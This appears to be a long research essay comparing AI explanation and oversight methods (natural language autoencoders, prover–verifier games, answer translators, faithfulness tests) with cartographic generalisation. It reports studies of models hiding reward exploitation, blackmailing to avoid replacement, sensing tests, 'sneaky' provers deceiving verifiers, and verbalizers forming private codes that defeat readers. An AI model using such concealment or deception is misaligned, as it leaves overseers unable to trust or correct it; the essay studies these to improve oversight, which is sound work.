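Zhang and Turner tested how much the reconstruction score depends on the descriptions being true. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one for which they told Claude to make every statement false. After the full training, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68, even though 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with only 0.7% of the second's.

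Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true details. Even when instructed to write nonsense, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an NLA they trained to write only a final paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. The second is that the false claims follow a pattern. If the verbalizer makes different false claims for different kinds of text, the reconstructor can learn which kind of text each claim goes with.

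A third experiment was more encouraging. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, and the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 steps of the second stage. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training on reconstruction can apparently remove useless statements much more easily than false ones.

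### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the difficulty goes beyond invented details. A verbalizer might write that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterizes what it does. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone.

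If someone replaced the second part with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. A false account that produced the same reconstruction would score as well as the true one. A map caption reading "Bern, a seaport" would likewise lead a traveller to the right city, even though Bern is inland.

The deletion test does not answer this argument. Šekrst and Geld point out that every claim in that test was about the text, so the test covered only the identifying kind. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. Šekrst and Geld would expect this if the score measures closeness to the activation and true claims about the text are the closest on average.

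Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure a similar gap on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor converted competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose result was closest to the real activation won. The verbalizer's description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against versions of itself with one claim altered. Guessing would win 50% of the time, and with a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, the result may be no better than guessing.

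The second figure may be less damaging than it looks, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were contradicted or unsupported. If Denamganaï used that NLA, many of the comparisons were probably between two false claims, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising.

In the extreme case, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. Šekrst and Geld imagine the verbalizer writing strings like "bagh kel kel 35", each standing for some direction among the numbers. The reconstruction could be perfect while a human reader learned nothing. Something close to this happened in early experiments without the warm start, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while the reconstruction score went up.

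A code hidden in normal-looking English would be harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. If information were hidden in the exact wording, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but the score dropped only slightly. Denamganaï also found that rewording did little harm. Another check is to use a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer and so could not have learned its code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compares scores from this kind of reconstructor with scores from the kind that did train with the verbalizer.

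Rewording would not expose a code made of false claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the claims. If the verbalizer consistently invented one kind of name for musicians and another for politicians, the reconstructor could use the pattern in any wording or language. Zhang and Turner's second NLA, which scored high but made almost no plausible claims, may have worked partly this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably lead to a hidden code.

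### Using the descriptions as leads

The best defence of NLAs is that their developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, use the descriptions to decide what to investigate and then check by other means, rather than asking anyone to accept the descriptions because of their score. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data. There they found prompts translated into English alongside answers still in the original language, a fault that is present in the data even if the descriptions were wrong about the model's "thoughts".

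The developers can also test a description by editing it. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The intervention worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments can show that a state affects the output, but they argue that the evidence comes entirely from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

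NLAs have also helped with a task close to an overseer's job. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so, then had AI agents try to find the underlying motive. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. Even with a success rate of 15% or less, a tool can still be worth using if a success is easy to confirm.

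Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because such claims are more often true. The evidence for this advice comes from claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld object that this approach works best where it is least needed. Anthropic knew the hidden motive in its exercise because it had planted it, but nobody has a known answer to check against when a model is really deceiving its developers.

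The same difficulty affects one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and in less than 1% of conversations with real users. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld agree that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that only registered the format of a benchmark would give the same results without being a belief about being tested.

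A description that mentions deception therefore gives an overseer reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the model is deceptive. A lack of such descriptions is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The verbalizer writes up to 500 tokens about every token it examines, so describing a 1,000-token answer in full could take half a million tokens, and researchers examine only a sample. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Descriptions of 50 sampled tokens per response revealed that suspicion less often than the model stated it.

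## Moving and enlarging: transit diagrams and answers rewritten so that they can be checked

Roth and colleagues treat displacing a feature and exaggerating it as separate operators. Mapmakers displace, or shift, a feature only to stop it overlapping a neighbour, and they keep its relations to the features around it as far as possible. If a river, a road and a railway run side by side through a narrow valley, the mapmaker spreads them apart but keeps the road in the middle. Mapmakers exaggerate a feature by enlarging a characteristic part of it to draw attention to it. For example, a harbour with a narrow entrance would look like a lake at a small scale, so the mapmaker widens the entrance.

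Moving and enlarging features both put deliberate errors on a map. These errors are harmless to readers who use the map as intended, but can mislead those who use it for something else. The same is true when AI developers have a model's solution rewritten so that someone can check it.

### What the Underground diagram keeps

The London Underground diagram moves almost every station from its true position. Mapmakers first printed the lines over street maps, which grew harder to read as the network spread. Harry Beck sketched an alternative in 1931, and the Underground adopted it in 1933. Guo (2010), in *Mind the Map!*, describes Beck's rules. Lines run only vertically, horizontally or at 45 degrees, in different colours. The diagram enlarges the centre, shrinks the outskirts and omits every surface feature except the Thames.

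Beck kept the order of the stations along each line and the places where lines meet. Passengers need this information to choose a line and a direction, know where to change, and count the stops until they get off. The bends in the tunnel don't matter, because a passenger can't take a wrong turning between stations. Enlarging the centre, a form of exaggeration, helps because most of the lines cross there.

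In exchange, the diagram gives up distance and direction. Notting Hill Gate is south of Paddington, but the diagram puts it to the west. Guo reports a test in which the diagram captured only about 4% of the variation in the real spatial relations.

Passengers will not accept every displacement. New York's 1972 subway map showed Central Park, which is long and narrow from north to south, as a wide rectangle running west to east. It also put the 50th Street station on Broadway to the west of the one on Eighth Avenue, when it is to the east. The city eventually dropped the map, and Guo blames the distortion. The misplaced station is the worse mistake by a mapmaker's standards, because it reverses the relative positions of two features, and passengers find out as soon as they reach the street.

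### Passengers who read distances off the diagram

Passengers often have a choice of routes, and then distance does matter. Guo tested whether the diagram influences which route they take, and reported the study in both the working paper and a 2011 journal article.

The data came from a survey of Underground passengers between 1998 and 2005, which recorded over 250,000 trips. Guo kept 18,894 of them, between 2,240 pairs of stations with more than one reasonable route. The survey had not asked which other routes people considered, so Guo generated likely alternatives by computer, which gave an average of 3.5 routes per pair. The study then used a standard model of choice, in which the probability of taking route i is

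P_i = e^(V_i) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + …)

V_i is a score for the route. It is the sum of the time on the train, the waiting time, the walking time, the number of changes and so on, each multiplied by a weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best predict the routes people took.

Guo measured the length of all 691 links between stations on the diagram by hand in Photoshop, then fitted the model with and without the diagram. Adding the diagram reduced the weight on train time by 70%. Passengers were 0.42% less likely to take a route if it was 10% longer on the diagram, and 0.19% less likely if it took 10% more time. Guo concludes that passengers trust the diagram about twice as much as their own experience. Among people who used the Underground at least five days a week, the ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.7.

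By these figures both effects are small. A route with a 50% chance of being chosen would drop to 49.8% if Beck's successors drew it a tenth longer. The symbols for changing trains also had a modest effect. The diagram shows Oxford Circus as a simple dot, which makes changing there look easy, and Guo estimates that this adds 516 changes on a typical weekday, at a station that handles more than 110,000.

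The comparison with "experience" is also doubtful. First-time users had no experience of the journey, yet their results were almost the same as everyone else's for both travel time and the diagram. Travel time may be a proxy for something else that passengers can see or ask about.

*Do you believe in transit schematic maps?* questions how far Guo's result holds in practice, because what people already know may interact with what they see on the diagram. It cites a study in which residents of Greater Paris, London and Berlin sketched their own regions. Their sketches matched the transit diagrams better than the geographical maps, but trained foreign participants did not show this effect, so residents may be following a picture of the city that they absorbed years ago. Either way, people judge distances from a diagram that was not designed to show them.

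### How a prover–verifier game works

A model's correct solution can still be of little use to the person who has to approve it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

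Their remedy was a game between two models, based on a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, a much smaller model, judges whether they are correct. The aim is a pair with two properties:

- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same type that is trying to fool it.

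A verifier can easily have one property without the other. If it accepts everything, it will never reject a good solution, but it will also accept every bad one. Rejecting everything has the opposite problem. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfect equilibrium of the game would have both properties, but the proof assumes provers that can compute anything. With real models, they looked for approximate versions.

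Training goes in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions, some right and some wrong, to problems with known answers.
2. The verifier learns to score the right ones higher than the wrong ones.
3. The prover trains in two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
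4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and start the next round.

The sneaky prover's role is to find the verifier's weaknesses. A trick that works in one round becomes a training example for the verifier in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the rest correctly, reaching 75, an error that a reader has to go back to the question to catch.

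The details of the reward matter. The prover makes several attempts at a problem, and the researchers compare each attempt's verifier score with the average. Suppose there are four attempts:

| Verifier's score relative to the average | Answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | right | +2 | −2 |
| +0.5 | wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | right | −1 | −1 |
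| −1.5 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets a lower reward for a right answer that doesn't convince the verifier than for a wrong answer that is slightly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness. Training went worse when they tried a reward that put correctness first, perhaps because the prover's two roles developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

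The verifier also has to be the right size. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both.

### The legibility tax

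Kirchner and colleagues trained against a small model in order to help people, so they tested people too. They gave 75 raters 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the prover. After dropping four raters who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, raters made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Over the rounds of the game, raters became faster and more accurate. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

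The helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover made half the possible improvement, which implies that the starting model scored around 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The name comes from Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where one of the taxes is the performance a system loses by being aligned.

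The evidence that people could resist a deliberately misleading solution is much weaker. Raters found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have learned or tired along the way, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the result is real, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that is better at fooling people.

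Newer models may show a similar trade-off between accuracy and legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning trace and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy and came second to last for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the four most accurate, came first, so a capable model does not have to write unhelpful traces. Kimi's traces were long and repetitive, though, which makes them more work for a human to read.

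### Rewriting a finished answer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the legibility tax because their prover had to solve the problem and convince the verifier with the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to make the result readable. In February 2026, Kim and Lee built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

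They first trained a solver purely for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a clean solution. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The rounds then proceed much as before. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

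| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation cost about one answer in a thousand, so on accuracy the tax had all but disappeared.

The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable. Kim and Lee used small, old models (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for solving and translating), changed several details of the original method, and stopped the ordinary game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their version lost 35 points, compared with about 20 for Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee also point out that the ordinary prover had no space to think before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score. If so, a scratchpad might remove much of the loss without a separate translator.

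They did not test any human readers either. The translations became shorter and more structured, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could check them more easily.

### What a faithfulness of 99.8% means

Kim and Lee report that the translator was faithful on 99.8% of the test problems. They count a rewrite as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it doesn't reflect how the solver reached that answer.

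The score is a weak test even of the translator's answers. The translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, so a high score mostly shows that the translator can copy. It is also instructed to give exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't check whether it does.

One of the paper's samples shows how much this allows. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version gives the 42, works out the 126, and then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has essentially the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Someone who followed the steps without going back to the question might well prefer the wrong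 answer.

In this one sample, the translator's version before training was wordy but included the addition. Kim and Lee present the version after training as an improvement because it gets straight to the point, and it still counts as perfectly faithful by their score.

A bigger problem arises when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The translator must then keep the wrong answer and make it convincing. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that in these cases the faithful and the sneaky translator are both trying to trick the verifier. They adjusted the reward so that, when the solver was wrong, a convincing rewrite received a penalty that grew with how convincing it was. But an unconvincing rewrite received a penalty of 2, more than any convincing rewrite could receive with their settings, so the translator gained nothing by letting the solver's mistake show. A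 sound verifier would reject a rewrite of a wrong answer anyway, but nobody has tested whether a person would.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) deals with a closely related case, reasoning that a model writes when it already knows the answer, and warns that this reasoning may merely justify the answer.

The translator has to keep only the solver's final answer, the equivalent of the terminus on a transit map. Beck moved the stations but kept their order and connections, which passengers rely on. A stricter score for translators would check whether the solver's steps survive in the same order with the same links between them. It would have to check the links as well as the numbers, because in the library sample 42, 126 and 168 all appear in the right order and only the addition that joins them is missing.

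### Checking the answer and judging the system

For someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right, it doesn't matter if the rewrite uses steps the solver didn't use. A valid argument from true premises proves its conclusion, no matter who thought of it or when. Claude said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, and although it didn't add them that way, carrying the 1 does show that the sum is 95. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility in their sense ignores how the prover reasoned.

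The same distinction arises in mathematics. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) notes that after OpenAI released a large batch of proofs in 2026, some people worried that the proofs gave no insight. That is a fair complaint about their value to mathematics. But if a proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, the theorem is true whether or not anyone learns from the proof.

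This only works if the reader can check the argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what checking requires when the checker is a person who makes mistakes. One of their examples is an organiser checking an AI's conference schedule for conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, checks each against fixed records, and rejects the schedule at the first failure, without needing to know how the AI made it.

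Suppose a schedule breaks ten of its 50 requirements. Fourteen random checks would miss all ten less than 5% of the time. If it breaks only one, the organiser would need 149 random checks to be as safe, so it would be better to go through all 50. More checks also make it more likely that a good schedule is rejected. If the organiser mistakes a satisfied requirement for a broken one 2% of the time, 14 checks will reject a good schedule about a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues' only experiments used language models as the checkers, so people's reliability at this has yet to be measured.

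Some answers have no argument to check. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words. If a translator explained a match by the shape of the nose, the reader could confirm that the noses look alike and still not know whether it was the same person. The explanation would persuade the reader only by making the system seem trustworthy.

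A rewrite is most misleading when the overseer wants to know how the system reasons, for example to decide whether to rely on it for the next problem. Suppose the solver in the library example had found 168 in a leaked answer key and said so in its working. A translator could replace that with the multiplication and the addition. The answer would match and every step would be valid, so the rewrite would pass both the verifier and the faithfulness score. This wouldn't matter to an overseer who only needed the number of books, but one who was deciding whether the system could do arithmetic would be misled, like a passenger who measures a walk on Beck's diagram.

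Separating the two models does have one advantage for this second kind of overseer. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning trace to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers can train only the rewrite and leave the trace alone. The overseer can then check the answer in the rewrite and look for leaked keys in the trace, which may be incomplete but has not been rewritten by a second model to make it convincing. This requires access to the raw trace, which most users of the leading commercial models do not have.

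## Measuring how much an explanation has lost

A rewritten solution can end with the model's answer and still leave out how the model got there, so a matching answer is a poor measure of how much the rewrite has lost. Mapmakers have a better test because they can compare a map with the ground.

### The 1947 map standards

For decades, US federal agencies judged their maps by the National Map Accuracy Standards, whose final version dates from 1947. On a map at a scale of 1:20,000 or smaller, no more than 10% of the tested points may be off by more than 1/50 of an inch on the map. At 1:24,000, 1/50 of an inch represents 40 feet (12.2 metres) on the ground.

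USGS, the US Geological Survey, tested a map by choosing at least 20 well-defined points, such as road junctions, and establishing their true positions with a more accurate survey. The standards limit how many errors may be large, but not how large those errors may be or what all the errors average. Suppose USGS tests two maps at 1:24,000:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the 20 points | 18 of 10 feet, 2 of 1,000 feet | 17 of 10 feet, 3 of 45 feet |
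| Share of points off by more than 40 feet | 10% | 15% |
| Average error | 109 feet | 15 feet |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Most people would rather use Map B. Later standards treat large errors differently. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Draft Geospatial Positioning Accuracy Standards Part 3* (1996) removes the pass mark. Mapmakers are instead to report the ground distance that 95% of errors fall within, and to correct any error at least twice as large as the intended accuracy allows. The 2024 standard from the American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS) uses only the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. This error is 316 feet for Map A and 20 feet for Map B.

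Under the 1947 standards, a map whose errors are within the limits must carry the sentence "This map complies with National Map Accuracy Standards" in its legend. A map whose errors exceed the limits must omit any mention of standard accuracy, so its readers don't learn how far it fell short. USGS tested only 10% of its mapping projects but printed the sentence on nearly all its maps at 1:250,000 and larger, because it had designed its methods to meet the standards. On most maps, the sentence was therefore based on the method rather than a test of that map. The current US Topo maps don't carry the sentence. USGS's *How accurate are US Topo maps* explains that they combine too many sources for one statement to cover, and that an attached file gives the accuracy of each source.

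### Four tests for AI explanations

Some explanation methods have their own scores, such as the replacement score for attribution graphs and the reconstruction score for descriptions of activations. Four other tests apply more widely. In the table, "weights" means the numbers a model learned in training.

| Test | What researchers change | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | They delete everything in the input except the parts the explanation picks out | Those parts are enough to produce the answer |
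| Comprehensiveness | They delete the parts the explanation picks out and keep the rest | The answer depends on those parts |
| Counterfactual test | They alter one thing in the input and compare the answers | The explanation mentions the thing if it affected the answer |
| Weight randomisation | They replace some or all of the weights with random numbers | The explanation depends on what the model learned |

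The first two tests share a weakness because they run the model on text with words missing. The model may never have seen such text in training, so a drop in confidence may show only that the text was unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts such a test as valid only if training prepared the model for inputs with gaps. Developers could also exploit the weakness. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that both scores can rise while the model's predictions and explanations stay the same.

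Counterfactual tests can avoid strange inputs by making realistic changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used image-editing software to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs. Eight models answered a question about each photograph before and after the edit. In the simplest version of the test, an explanation fails only if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. This version is too easy to pass, because if removing the object changes only 5 answers in 100, a model that never mentions it still scores 95%. The models' actual scores were often close to the maximum.

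A stricter version measures how far each edit shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, then checks whether explanations mention the objects that matter most. Explanations often left out objects whose removal caused a large shift, and some mentioned objects that made little difference. Explanations written after the answer did better on this measure than reasoning written before it, which is surprising because only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer. The models' built-in reasoning modes were turned off where possible, so the result may not hold for the long traces that reasoning models write.

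Weight randomisation detects heat maps that depend on the picture more than on the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image classifier and found that heat maps from one method, SplitLRP, hardly changed (similarity scores of 0.99 and 1.00). Those heat maps therefore reveal little about what the layers learned. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass, because new weights would give new speckles.

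### Why the tests disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model reads the review "superb, not bad" and is 90% sure that it is positive. One explanation picks out "superb" and another picks out "not". These are the model's probabilities for shortened versions of the review:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, not bad | 90% |
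| superb | 90% |
| not | 40% |
| not bad | 80% |
| superb, bad | 50% |

"Superb" scores better on sufficiency, because the probability stays at 90% with that word alone but falls to 40% with "not" alone. "Not" scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the probability by 40 points, compared with 10 for deleting "superb". Both results are correct. "Superb" is enough to produce the answer, but the answer also depends on "not", because without it "bad" counts against the film.

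Tests of written explanations also often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail measures of faithfulness to four models' explanations on a set of commonsense questions. On average, the measures disagreed on 48% of the explanations, close to the roughly 50% expected if one of them were replaced with a coin toss.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine why these criteria disagree. They analyse eight criteria for explanations that score or select parts of an input, and find that each depends on three choices: which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Infidelity, one of the eight, is the average squared error when the explanation's scores are used to predict how much altering the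 input will change the output. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because a set of highlighted words doesn't state a claim about the model. It could mean that these words were enough, or that the model needed them, and better measurement can't settle which was meant. The researchers rule out measurement error and rival ideas of faithfulness as causes. All eight criteria ask whether the explanation makes a correct claim about the model. The researchers advise developers and auditors to decide what the explanation claims in each use, choose a test that fits that claim, and publish the choice with their reasons. The reasons can come from the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it.

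Their example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit, giving the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose those reasons. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in risk score among the factors, and selects those with the largest shares.

The choice of reference applicant affects which reasons rank highest. Wells Fargo's researchers illustrated the method with an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. The method also allows a reference applicant who only just qualified, which Shanklin and colleagues prefer because the notice should tell people where they fell short of approval.

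Dividing up the difference is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

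Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone can miss factors that matter. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one doesn't remove it, so neither would appear on the notice. Tests that cut one connection at a time miss backup routes in a circuit for the same reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve this problem. Their framework identifies the choices auditors need to defend, but often gives no guidance on what to choose.

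### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Monitorability is how well a given reader or automated monitor can detect a target behaviour from what it is shown. Li and colleagues use two case studies to argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse.

The first is the jury of language models that graded security analyses. Even with the reference answer, it scored 0.42 on the analyses by a model called DeepSeek-14B, below the 0.53 it would have scored by grading everything "correct". Across the three models it reviewed, it marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. When Li and colleagues told the jury to require quoted code for each condition a flaw requires, it graded almost nothing as correct. The task was difficult but feasible, since two people who graded the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed with each other at 0.56, on a scale where 0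 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15.

Li and colleagues also found some evidence that DeepSeek-14B's traces reflected its computation. They identified a pattern in its activations associated with spotting a vulnerability, then neutralised it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random patterns. This evidence is weak, since chance would produce such a result about 5% of the time, and it doesn't show that the traces were faithful. But the jury had the reference answer, so unfaithful traces can't explain its failure.

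The tutoring-assistant example comes from the second study. Its monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether a false hint about an expert's opinion had swayed the answer. To find where in the model the hint took effect, Li and colleagues copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer returned. If one place carried the hint's effect, copying activations there should have helped more in swayed cases than in unswayed ones. One scan gave a promising result that did not replicate on new cases, and none of the seven tests isolated a compact mechanism.

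The monitor could identify the swayed cases without the traces, because they were exactly the cases with the hinted answer. The test was therefore too easy to show that traces help a monitor, but it does show that a monitor's success is not evidence that a trace is faithful.

Li and colleagues accept that newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 would probably do better than their jury, but they argue that a better monitor still wouldn't show that a trace is faithful. Once monitors outperform people, agreement with human graders will no longer prove that a monitor is right. Researchers would need some other standard, such as running a reported attack to see whether it works.

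### Where the analogy with maps breaks down

Surveyors can check a map by independently measuring the position of a road junction. Researchers have no equivalent check for most AI explanations. A developer can read every weight in a model and record every number it computes on a prompt, which is far more than surveyors know about the ground. But explanations use words, features or diagrams, and researchers have no agreed description of the model in those terms to compare them with.

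There may be no single correct description of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits can remain after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. The paper argues that researchers who believe a network runs one particular algorithm would still need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

Map standards handle a similar difficulty by limiting what they test. The 1947 standards exclude soil boundaries and the edges of woodland because nobody can locate them precisely enough on the ground. USGS adds that names and road classes can also be wrong, but that mapmakers can't quantify those errors. Anyone can check a claim that a model answered "168", just as they can check the position of a road junction. A claim that the model was unsure, or was trying to please the user, is more like the edge of a wood because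 it is hard to pin down precisely, and overseers often care most about claims of this kind.

### Partial substitutes for a survey

Interventions are the most direct substitute, because researchers change something inside the model and measure what happens. But the change can distort the result. To test a circuit, for example, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model, often with signals from a different prompt, and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit then receives inputs it normally wouldn't.

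Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied pairs of same-sized circuits that four standard methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the usual faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. The researchers tried restoring some of the original signals for 100 selected errors of this kind, and in 96 of them the circuit that matched more often then ranked higher.

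Most of these errors were minor. On average, the circuit with the higher score matched the model's answers only one or two percentage points less often. Geng and colleagues also had to replace signals to count the matching answers, so their measure is subject to some of the same distortion as the score they used it to check.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing explanation methods on models whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr converts a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the program is the correct explanation. InterpBench retrains these networks to make their weights look more natural while keeping the mechanism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) turned such networks into a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 annotated parts. *Pando* (2026) similarly uses models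 whose behaviour follows a known decision tree.

Testing a faithfulness score on a model whose mechanism is known can expose serious failures. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues replaced the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, and the score ranked the wrong circuit above the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons. On average, those wrong circuits matched 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers. When they used signals from other prompts instead of zeros, the error rate was 1%.

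Artificial models can make a test look more reliable than it is. With signals from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two discovered circuits higher in 8.7% of pairs on the artificial InterpBench models and 18.0% on ordinary language models. The tasks also differed, so the use of artificial models may not explain the whole gap.

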